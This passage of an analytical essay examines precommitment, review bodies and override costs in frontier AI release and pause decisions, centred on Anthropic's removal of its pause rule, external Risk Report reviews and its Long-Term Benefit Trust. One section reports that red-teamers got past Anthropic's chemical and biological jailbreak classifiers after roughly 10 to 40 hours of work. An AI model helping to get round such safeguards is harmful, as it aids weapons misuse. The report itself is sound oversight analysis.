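# Precommitment and review bodies in frontier AI release and pause decisions

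## What precommitment and delegation mean for an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. For each new model, the company makes a release decision about whether to offer it to customers or the public, in full or with limits. The company may also face a pause decision about whether to stop or slow the model's training, testing or internal deployment. Internal deployment is use within the company, and it can begin long before any release. Since 2023 many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as help with biological weapons, and what it does when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such policies. Nine contain conditions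 for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

These conditions are promises about future conduct, and a company makes them when it would lose little by keeping them. Later it has a finished model worth a great deal of money, and the people who made the promises usually still have the power to drop them. One proposed remedy is delegation, which means giving the decision, or a veto over it, to a person or body that would not otherwise make it. A review body here is any group inside or outside the company that examines a model or a risk report and advises on, approves or blocks a release or further development. Whether such a body helps depends a good deal on who can take the decision back from it, and what consequences they would face for doing so.

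### Ulysses and the mast

Precommitment means restricting one's later choices in advance because one expects to be tempted or pressed to choose differently. The usual example comes from the *Odyssey*, where the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. She tells him to plug his companions' ears with wax and, if he wants to listen himself, to have them tie him to the mast. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with her instructions.

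The social theorist Jon Elster drew a definition of precommitment from the story of Ulysses. As Verbeek (2007) restates it, a person commits herself if she acts today so that her options tomorrow are a proper subset of the options she would otherwise have had. Elster insists on constraints like Ulysses's ropes, rather than willpower, because he thinks that to prefer x to y is to choose x when offered both. On this view, nobody can choose against her preference of the moment. If Ulysses will prefer the Sirens once he hears them, resolving beforehand to resist them won't help him.

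Corporate promises rarely meet Elster's definition. A company that publishes a pause rule keeps every option it had before, including publishing a different rule. Such promises are closer to an example in Schelling (1978), *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, of smokers who carry no cigarettes and have to bum them from other people. This makes smoking harder but still possible. Schelling describes such people as two selves competing for control, where the wayward self needs to win only occasionally to spoil the other's plan. Release decisions are similarly lopsided, because a developer has to hold back a dangerous model every time, and a single lapse may be enough to undo its restraint.

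Pelc (2026) asks in *Ulysses Unbound* how the crew can know which Ulysses to trust, and delegation raises the same problem. The man straining at the ropes is still their captain. Plugging the crew's ears with wax is a crude solution, because it blocks out his voice along with the Sirens' song, and they would row on even if he had spotted a reef. A review body must instead listen to the developer's reasons for going ahead and judge whether they reflect a real concern or the temptation that the precommitment was meant to guard against.

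### Why a promised pause may fail

Like Ulysses hearing the Sirens, a developer can be tempted at the moment of decision. In this case, its opinion of the danger has not changed since it made the promise, but it breaks the promise because the revenue is now within reach.

Breaking the promise may be right, however, when the developer has new information. Perhaps the original test was a poor one, or a safeguard now works that did not exist before. Developers leave room for this. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google reserves the right to change its approach as it learns. If a model reaches an early-warning threshold, Google's response may include moving the threshold, provided Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. That is reasonable when the judgement is honest, but outsiders can't easily tell an honest change of mind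 from one driven by temptation, and the developer may not be able to either.

For example, in an earlier version of its framework, quoted in METR's survey, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. The matching sentence in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), omits those two words and refers only to a table of measures. Readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether Meta changed it because it had learned something or because it wanted more discretion.

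The remaining reason is competition. A developer may be willing to pause but see no point in it, because a rival will release a similar model anyway. Google's framework lets the company consider what other public models can already do when it decides whether the risk of a release is acceptable. If those models are as capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk from Google's own model "is likely low". This reasoning is sound for any one company, but if every company in the industry follows it, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

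A fixed rule, such as "no release above this test score", helps a developer resist temptation because it leaves no room for argument, as long as breaking it has consequences. For the same reason, it adapts poorly to new information, and the company that wrote it can repeal it, as Anthropic did with its pause rule in 2026. The main argument for a review body is that members with no share in the revenue can resist temptation and still change their decision when the evidence changes.

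A review board can do very little about competitors. Even an honest board may well conclude that pausing would protect nobody if a rival's equally dangerous model is already on the market. Only an agreement among the developers, or a law that binds them all, removes that reason not to pause. Such an agreement needs some way to detect cheating and to stop members from leaving. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more have since joined, do not go that far. According to METR, the companies agreed to publish protocols, and each company wrote its own.

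### Formal and real authority

A formal veto can give its holder very little control over decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions, and models how one person can hold the first while another holds the second. In the model, an agent proposes projects to a principal, who has the right to decide. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth; the principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent is informed, she does best to approve whatever he proposes, because their interests partly overlap and a blind choice of her own could be much worse. The agent, who has no formal authority, therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e.

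To use invented numbers, suppose a board committee studies the evidence closely enough to form its own view of 30% of the models that come before it, while the staff who tested them are well informed about 90%. The staff then make the decision in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of cases, even though the committee has a veto in all of them.

Overload and urgency both increase the agent's real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model, and a board in the middle of a release race is likely to face both. Their example is a company director who gets involved only when the annual report arrives, and by then usually has to sign it. They also find that an agent may tell the principal less when she can overrule him and their aims differ widely, because he worries about how she will use the information. If that carries over to AI, a developer's staff may tell a reviewer with a veto less than they would tell an adviser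 without one.

One of their footnotes contains a partial remedy. If one of the possible projects would harm the principal, and the agent can prove facts to her rather than merely assert them, then even an uninformed principal has some leverage. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. For AI releases, this suggests that reviewers who cannot test a model themselves still have some authority if the default is "no" and the developer has to make the case for "yes".

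### Override cost and the relocation objection

Even a well-informed review body can be overruled, because the company that gave it the decision can take the decision back. The override cost is the financial, staffing, legal or reputational harm the delegating party suffers if it ignores, replaces or abolishes the body. The idea appears in Aghion and Tirole as "contingent delegation". A principal (here, the developer) lets an agent (the review body) decide but can reverse the decision at a cost c. The stakes are either smaller or larger than c, so the principal lets the decision stand when they are small and reverses it when they are large. Aghion and Tirole's examples are a president whom a legislature can impeach and a management team that can lose control in a takeover. This result is awkward for AI, because high-stakes decisions are the ones people want a review body for.

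The economist Bennett McCallum described the general form of this worry in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), writing about governments that hand monetary policy to a central bank under contract. He argued that such contracts do not overcome the motive for breaking the promise but "merely relocate it", because a government tempted to inflate is just as tempted to leave the contract unenforced. The relocation objection to AI review bodies is similarly that a developer that would break its own pause rule would also replace the board that enforced the rule.

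Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, replied that political institutions can make renegotiating a delegation slow, less rewarding, or impossible. If they are right, moving the problem may be worthwhile, because it can move to where giving in is harder. Its value then depends on how the difficulty of overriding the delegation compares with the gain from doing so.

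### An invented example

All the figures here are made up. Releasing a model is worth G = $1bn to its developer. The model causes a disaster with probability p. The disaster costs the developer L = $20bn and society as a whole, including the developer, H = $200bn.

A developer that counts only its own gains and losses releases the model if G is greater than pL, which means p is below G/L = 5%. A board that weighs society's loss against the same gain releases it if p is below G/H = 0.5%. (A board that also counted the benefits to users would set a somewhat higher limit.) The board therefore changes the decision only when p is between 0.5% and 5%, where the developer would release the model and the board would not.

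If p is 2%, the expected loss is $0.4bn for the developer and $4bn for society, and the board refuses. The developer would gain G − pL = $0.6bn by overriding the board, so the refusal stands only if overriding would cost the developer more than that.

Now fix the override cost at $1bn, comfortably enough for the case just described, and let the value of a release grow.

| Value of release, G | Developer would release if p is below | Board would release if p is below | Developer's net gain from release at p = 2%, before override cost | Range of p in which the board changes the outcome |
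|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 5% | 0.5% | $0.6bn | 0.5% to 5% |
| $2bn | 10% | 1% | $1.6bn | 5% to 10% |
| $3bn | 15% | 1.5% | $2.6bn | 10% to 15% |
| $5bn | 25% | 2.5% | $4.6bn (the board approves) | 20% to 25% |

At p = 2%, the board's refusal holds until G reaches $1.4bn. Between $1.4bn and $4bn, the board refuses and the developer overrides it. Above $4bn, the board approves because the gain exceeds society's expected loss.

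The last column is more troubling. Once G has outgrown the override cost, the veto has an effect only in a range five percentage points wide (the override cost divided by L), just below the developer's own limit, where the developer was already close to holding the model back. For the board's veto to stay effective, the override cost must rise with G. A fixed fine or a week of bad press doesn't rise with G, but a penalty set as a share of revenue does, and the threatened departure of staff who become more valuable as the company does might too.

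The example assumes that everybody knows p. In practice, the board probably gets its estimate from the developer's staff. If they report 0.4% when the truth is 2%, the board approves the release and the override cost has no effect, however high it is. Competitors also change the calculation. If a rival's model is already public and this release would add only 0.3 percentage points to the chance of disaster, society's added expected loss is $0.6bn against a gain of $1bn, so the board approves and is correct by its own standard.

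### Kinds of review body

A staff panel is made up of employees who review models before launch. They tend to know the most about the model, but management can overrule or reassign them with few consequences beyond some resignations and leaks. A board committee has the legal powers of directors, but it usually learns about a model from the managers it is supposed to check, and whoever elects the directors can change its membership. A trust is a separate legal body that may hold rights over the company, such as the right to appoint some of its directors. Its influence on any single release is therefore indirect, and how hard it is to override depends on how hard its founding documents are to amend.

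Outside reviewers are testing firms, academics or government institutes that examine a model, often by invitation. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says the company gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from firms including Apollo Research. Such reviewers may be able to embarrass a developer, but they cannot stop it unless a contract or a law gives them a veto. A regulator gets its power from statute, and a developer cannot abolish it. But the developer can still pay the penalty or lobby for a different law, and the government that set up the regulator can overrule it, so the relocation objection applies to regulators as well as to companies.

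Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue for outside oversight in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, noting that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set risk thresholds as well as check them, and they doubt the independence of cross-industry bodies funded almost entirely by the leading developers. Outside oversight would help with temptation and drifting thresholds, but it would make decisions harder to override only if the outsiders also had legal power.

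There is reason to expect that developers will not volunteer to delegate release decisions, because few decisions matter more to an AI company than whether it may sell its best AI system. In Aghion and Tirole's model, leaving aside the effect on the agent's initiative, a principal delegates decisions that matter much less to her than to the agent, and keeps those on which she cannot trust him to share her aims.

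### Who decides at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

An internal forum called Launch Review must approve model releases at Google DeepMind. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of its parent company, Alphabet, which advises on long-term risks and opportunities. Under the April 2026 framework, a model that has reached one of Google's tracked or critical levels of dangerous capability can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google does not identify that function. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, objects that the governance section leaves out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

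Google's review of deployment safeguards also leaves out most of the pause decision. For misuse risks, Google requires adequate safeguards only before external release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires them before high-risk internal use. It does not require them before further development in either case, where the condition is instead adequate security for the model.

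Meta is more specific about who decides. Its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to ask for more testing, demand further safeguards or approve the model. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, and the same two officials assign the model's risk level earlier in the process. Meta's board of directors oversees product and regulatory compliance, which is not the same as voting on a particular release. Formal authority over release therefore sits with management, and the board would have to act outside the ordinary procedure to stop one.

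Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* refers to a central oversight process that verifies before release that the company has dealt with the risks appropriately. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) treats the "risk-informed deployment decision" as a matter of governance, alongside oversight and reporting channels. Such a central check at least separates verification from the product team, but its real authority depends on who can overrule it.

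xAI, which makes the Grok models, promises in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) to go ahead with the development, sale or use of a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". That is a broad promise. METR's survey, six months earlier, did not count xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. But xAI names no person or body that makes the determination, so the document identifies nobody whose refusal the company's management would have to override.

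## Anthropic's pause rule and its removal in 2026

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a rule that it would stop if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic wrote the rule, judged when it applied and could amend it. The rule's history is therefore a fair test of a published rule without a review body.

### The rule of September 2023

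The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels used for dangerous pathogens. An ASL-2 model showed early signs of dangerous capabilities. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or would succeed at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

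Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mainly security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), had to be in place before Anthropic trained a model of that level. Deployment measures had to be in place before anyone inside or outside the company used the model. If Anthropic became able to build a model before it could put these safeguards in place, it would pause training, delay release, or both. The rule therefore covered pause decisions as well as release decisions, whereas Google's framework mostly doesn't cover pauses.

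Anthropic could lower a model's level if the world's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find. But in a footnote, it ruled out counting other companies' language models as a reason, because that would encourage a race to the bottom.

Anthropic's policy had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, published the post on the day of the rewrite. METR had suggested wording for such an escape clause. Under that wording, a developer could continue if it thought that its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them. It would then have to make the embarrassing admission to its staff, its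 board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic kept the power to amend the policy. In the 2023 text, it promised a formal process for changing the safety levels. Under the 2026 versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who administers the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

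### Loosening before 2026

Anthropic changed the policy three times before it removed the pause rule. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. The ability to replicate autonomously now led to further testing and no longer triggered ASL-3 safeguards by itself. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to rush. In its public change log, the company admitted to some small breaches of the first version, such as finishing one round of evaluations three days late.

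In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models of the level below. Version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on theft, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into effect for the first time that month.

Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some of them are good. For example, few employees could steal a model, and the main danger at ASL-3 was that large numbers of outsiders would misuse one. But a precommitment is supposed to hold when the time comes to meet it, and Anthropic was rewriting a security requirement in the month that it had to meet it.

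After these revisions, the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described the central promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed that commitment. Anthropic replaced it with a table that separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The two can differ greatly. For example, Anthropic recommends that once AI can dramatically speed up research, developers make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not steal and misuse their models. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and published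 risk reports.

Anthropic justified removing the rule by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It also promises to delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risk under control and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless or nobody can tell whether the rivals are careful.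 Anthropic expects to be in such a race, where the temptation to continue is strongest.

Anthropic kept much of the earlier policy, including its existing ASL-3 protections, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for anonymous reports of violations, and a ban on employment terms that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. An outside firm still checks about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

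The main additions were two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for safety work that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models, then inform the board and the Trust.

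The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic had ruled out this argument in 2023 but now allows it with these two additional approvals.

### Changes since version 3.0

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
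| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons as the ability to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the research threshold again; reduces the number of staff who must receive the unredacted Risk Report; requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions |

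Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists nothing later than version 3.4.

The research threshold matters most because a model counts as "highly capable" only once Anthropic decides that the model has crossed that threshold. Both the promises to delay and the duty to get an external review depend on that decision. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4 (2026), the threshold is met if the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

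Doubling the pace is a demanding standard, because if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale (computing power multiplied by improvements in algorithms), a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Version 3.4 also excludes the case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic says that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and that this has proved hard to define. That may well be true, but the company has rewritten its most important trigger twice in the five months after introducing it.

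### Karnofsky's case against a fixed rule

Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for a year, and he defends it without much regret. He thinks a company acting alone should sometimes pause, but he has very little confidence that anyone can write down the right conditions in advance, since they depend on the politics of the moment and on whether the evidence of danger would persuade other people. A rule that gets them wrong can force a costly halt that nobody thinks is useful, or keep safety staff on work that is no longer the most important.

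Karnofsky's main example is security. People generally took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its most advanced models from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such security ready by then without pausing development, "potentially for years", or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

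The policy put pressure on the staff who assessed the models. If they found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a halt that could badly damage the company and, in Karnofsky's view, do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capabilities, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. Anthropic's log partly supports his account. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a lower research threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

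This is a serious objection to the rule as Anthropic ran it, because the test was vague, the penalty was severe, and the company applying the test was also the one that would suffer the penalty. But it is also an argument for delegation, since Anthropic could have kept the penalty and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the line. Version 3.0 instead relieved the pressure by removing the penalty.

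Karnofsky also argues that a developer can spend years in a "grey zone", unable to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. Over nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in this zone could not show others why they should pause too, and he expects it would look alarmist.

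However, the same example shows that a rule can work when the evidence is uncertain. Doubt alone was enough to trigger the ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic adopted them. It could do so because those safeguards did not require it to stop building models. Karnofsky's objection is strongest where the only available safeguard is to stop building them.

His remaining argument is that one company's pause may achieve nothing. He believes that some firms not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company near the front of the race is a more credible advocate of a general slowdown than one that has dropped out. He expected that if Anthropic kept the old rule until it needed the escape clause, using the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could scrap such promises when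 they became inconvenient.

He rejects the idea that Anthropic could change the policy at will, since the revision took a year of hard work. By that account, overriding the rule required a long internal effort and lost Anthropic some trust outside the company. But that burden was small compared with a pause that might have lasted for years.

### What the rule achieved

The best evidence that the rule changed Anthropic's behaviour is the company's work against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. These are separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers. Karnofsky says researchers prioritised this work largely because of the policy.

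Karnofsky gives the policy even more credit for getting the rest of the company to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide on exemptions, and make sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms used the same protections. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very like the policy. He advised on this work, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he also admits he is unsure it was worth the effort. His view of the policy's effect on security is more mixed. He thinks it increased investment, but that perhaps too much went into limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems and too little into routine improvements.

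Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed the success in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He believed that about ten hours of effort would break the defences of basically any model, and that this delay would be trivial for someone building a biological weapon. His main example involved a chemical weapon outside the stated scope of Anthropic's defences. A member of the team behind that example replied that they had later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours of work, and that the flaw had since been fixed. The filters therefore delayed those attackers by about a working week, which is somewhat useful against amateurs but much less so against a well-organised group.

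In this case the rule worked as a deadline. The model had to wait until the defences were ready, and Anthropic got them ready. Karnofsky hopes that the Roadmap's public goals will have the same effect without the threat of a halt, because staff will be embarrassed to miss them. There is some early evidence for this. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. But it chose that goal partly because it looked achievable, and it judged the result itself.

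### Whether it was ever a commitment

Habryka's larger complaint is that Anthropic broke a promise. He recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. They contrasted it with vaguer assurances about not advancing the state of AI, and told him to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. As an example, he quoted an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Habryka thinks that a company that can change its promise to pause at any time has not committed itself to pausing, and that a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea when the time came.

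He compared the policy to a website's promise never to share its users' private messages. If the site later used a clause in its terms to change the promise and then sent the messages to strangers, users would feel deceived even though the terms allowed it.

Hubinger replied that Habryka had misread the exchange. He said he had been answering someone who claimed that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. In his view it did, and whether the company might change the policy later was a separate question. He added that the case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into law, which he now considered extremely unlikely.

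Hubinger's distinction is correct, but it does little to help people who relied on the promise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself in advance. The company had encouraged that impression in formal documents as well as in conversation. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic said it was adopting its policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

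Habryka is right by Elster's definition. He also points out that other people make plans around a promise, a problem that Karnofsky's account largely leaves out. Habryka had long argued that no AI company could keep its models safe from state hackers without drastic measures, and that Anthropic would change its standard before having to meet it. People who wanted the United States to build powerful AI before China told him that theft could not be so hard to prevent, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy had they known better.

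### How external review of Risk Reports works

Version 3.0 gave outsiders a role they did not have under the old pause rule. Anthropic must obtain at least one external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk for themselves. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each determine that the public version leaves out too much. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review at other times.

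Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they should not depend entirely on companies like it for their income. Karnofsky expected suitable reviewers to be hard to find, because many Anthropic employees share social circles with people at the non-profits that could do the work, and might donate to those non-profits. He gave that as one reason for setting the mandatory trigger so high. Another was that Anthropic would have little recourse if a reviewer it had chosen criticised it unfairly on the basis of confidential evidence.

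Anthropic gives reviewers the full report, except what it must withhold for legal reasons, within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. It asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the reasoning, state where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and judge whether the redactions in the public version are fair. They may criticise the report and the company's conduct, but may not reveal confidential information.

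The external reviewers cannot block anything. By the time a report reaches them, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it, and many of the models it covers are already in use. Anthropic hopes to move the external review ahead of the board's, but has not promised to. The review can influence later decisions mainly by embarrassing the company, which says it wants the public and its own employees to take the reviewers' judgements seriously.

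Employees who have read the whole report can act as a check by objecting if the public version hides too much. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted report. Version 3.4 guarantees it to only 200 people, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth as reasons for the change.

### The reviews so far

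When Karnofsky announced the new policy, he mentioned a partial pilot review that had covered one of Anthropic's four areas of risk, and said that a review of the first Risk Report was under way. A more detailed example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, which examines one section of the August report. METR had a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

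METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A review should bring out this kind of disagreement, because Anthropic's own staff had an interest in the answer. The disagreement had no formal effect, though, since the policy depends on what Anthropic concludes. METR's review also came almost four months after 15 July, which is a long time in AI development.

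Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from the company's share prospectus. Anthropic based its finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The quoted passage does not mention METR, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the review made a difference. No release or pause is known to have resulted from any of these reviews.

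Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could at least learn about a model before the company decides what to do with it.

### A threshold met and a release paused

The November announcement gives some idea of what the old rule might have done. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, for AI that could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities, and Karnofsky had expected it to force a pause or something close to one. But the old threshold applied to particular models, and Anthropic judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the new threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The old rule might therefore not have applied yet. Still, less than nine months after dropping the rule, Anthropic was close to the point where keeping it would have been most burdensome. Karnofsky had foreseen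 this and wanted to change the rule early because a last-minute change would have looked worse.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also revealed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Version 3.4 required neither step unless one of the two competitor scenarios applied.

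The pause supports Karnofsky's view that a company without a rule may still hold back. It also casts some doubt on his estimate of the cost, because the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors might react differently to a pause that lasted for years.

But a voluntary pause depends on the company's own judgement. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and hardly argues for it. If he is right, the promise to stop depends on the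 company's leaders giving up a belief that they have strong reasons to keep. The 2023 rule at least named conditions that outsiders could compare with the company's conduct.

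## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's chief executive answers to a board of directors, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of that board. The Trust has up to five members, whom Anthropic describes as independent and financially disinterested. They have no general veto over releases. Anthropic gave them the power to choose directors, hoping that directors chosen by people with no stake in the revenue would supervise management differently from directors chosen by investors.

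Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but directors are normally elected by stockholders, who tend to want profit. Anthropic wrote that it designed the Trust to give directors the right accountability and incentives at "key junctures", where the company's decisions would have consequences far beyond itself. The release of a dangerous model would presumably be such a juncture.

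Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had served as Anthropic's outside counsel, described the mechanism in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect directors, and the number they can elect was set to rise over time. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), they have had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

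### The trustees

Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. One of the five seats was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The *Form S-1* lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise, but none of these four is known mainly for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in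 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, trustees who can't evaluate a model themselves will leave much of the real authority with the staff who can.

Letting trustees pick their own successors stops management from packing the Trust, but not from hiring trustees away. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar's conduct as a trustee. But the rule that trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic is weaker if they can acquire one by taking a job there. A ban on joining the company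 for some years after leaving the Trust would be an easy fix.

### Four seats out of seven

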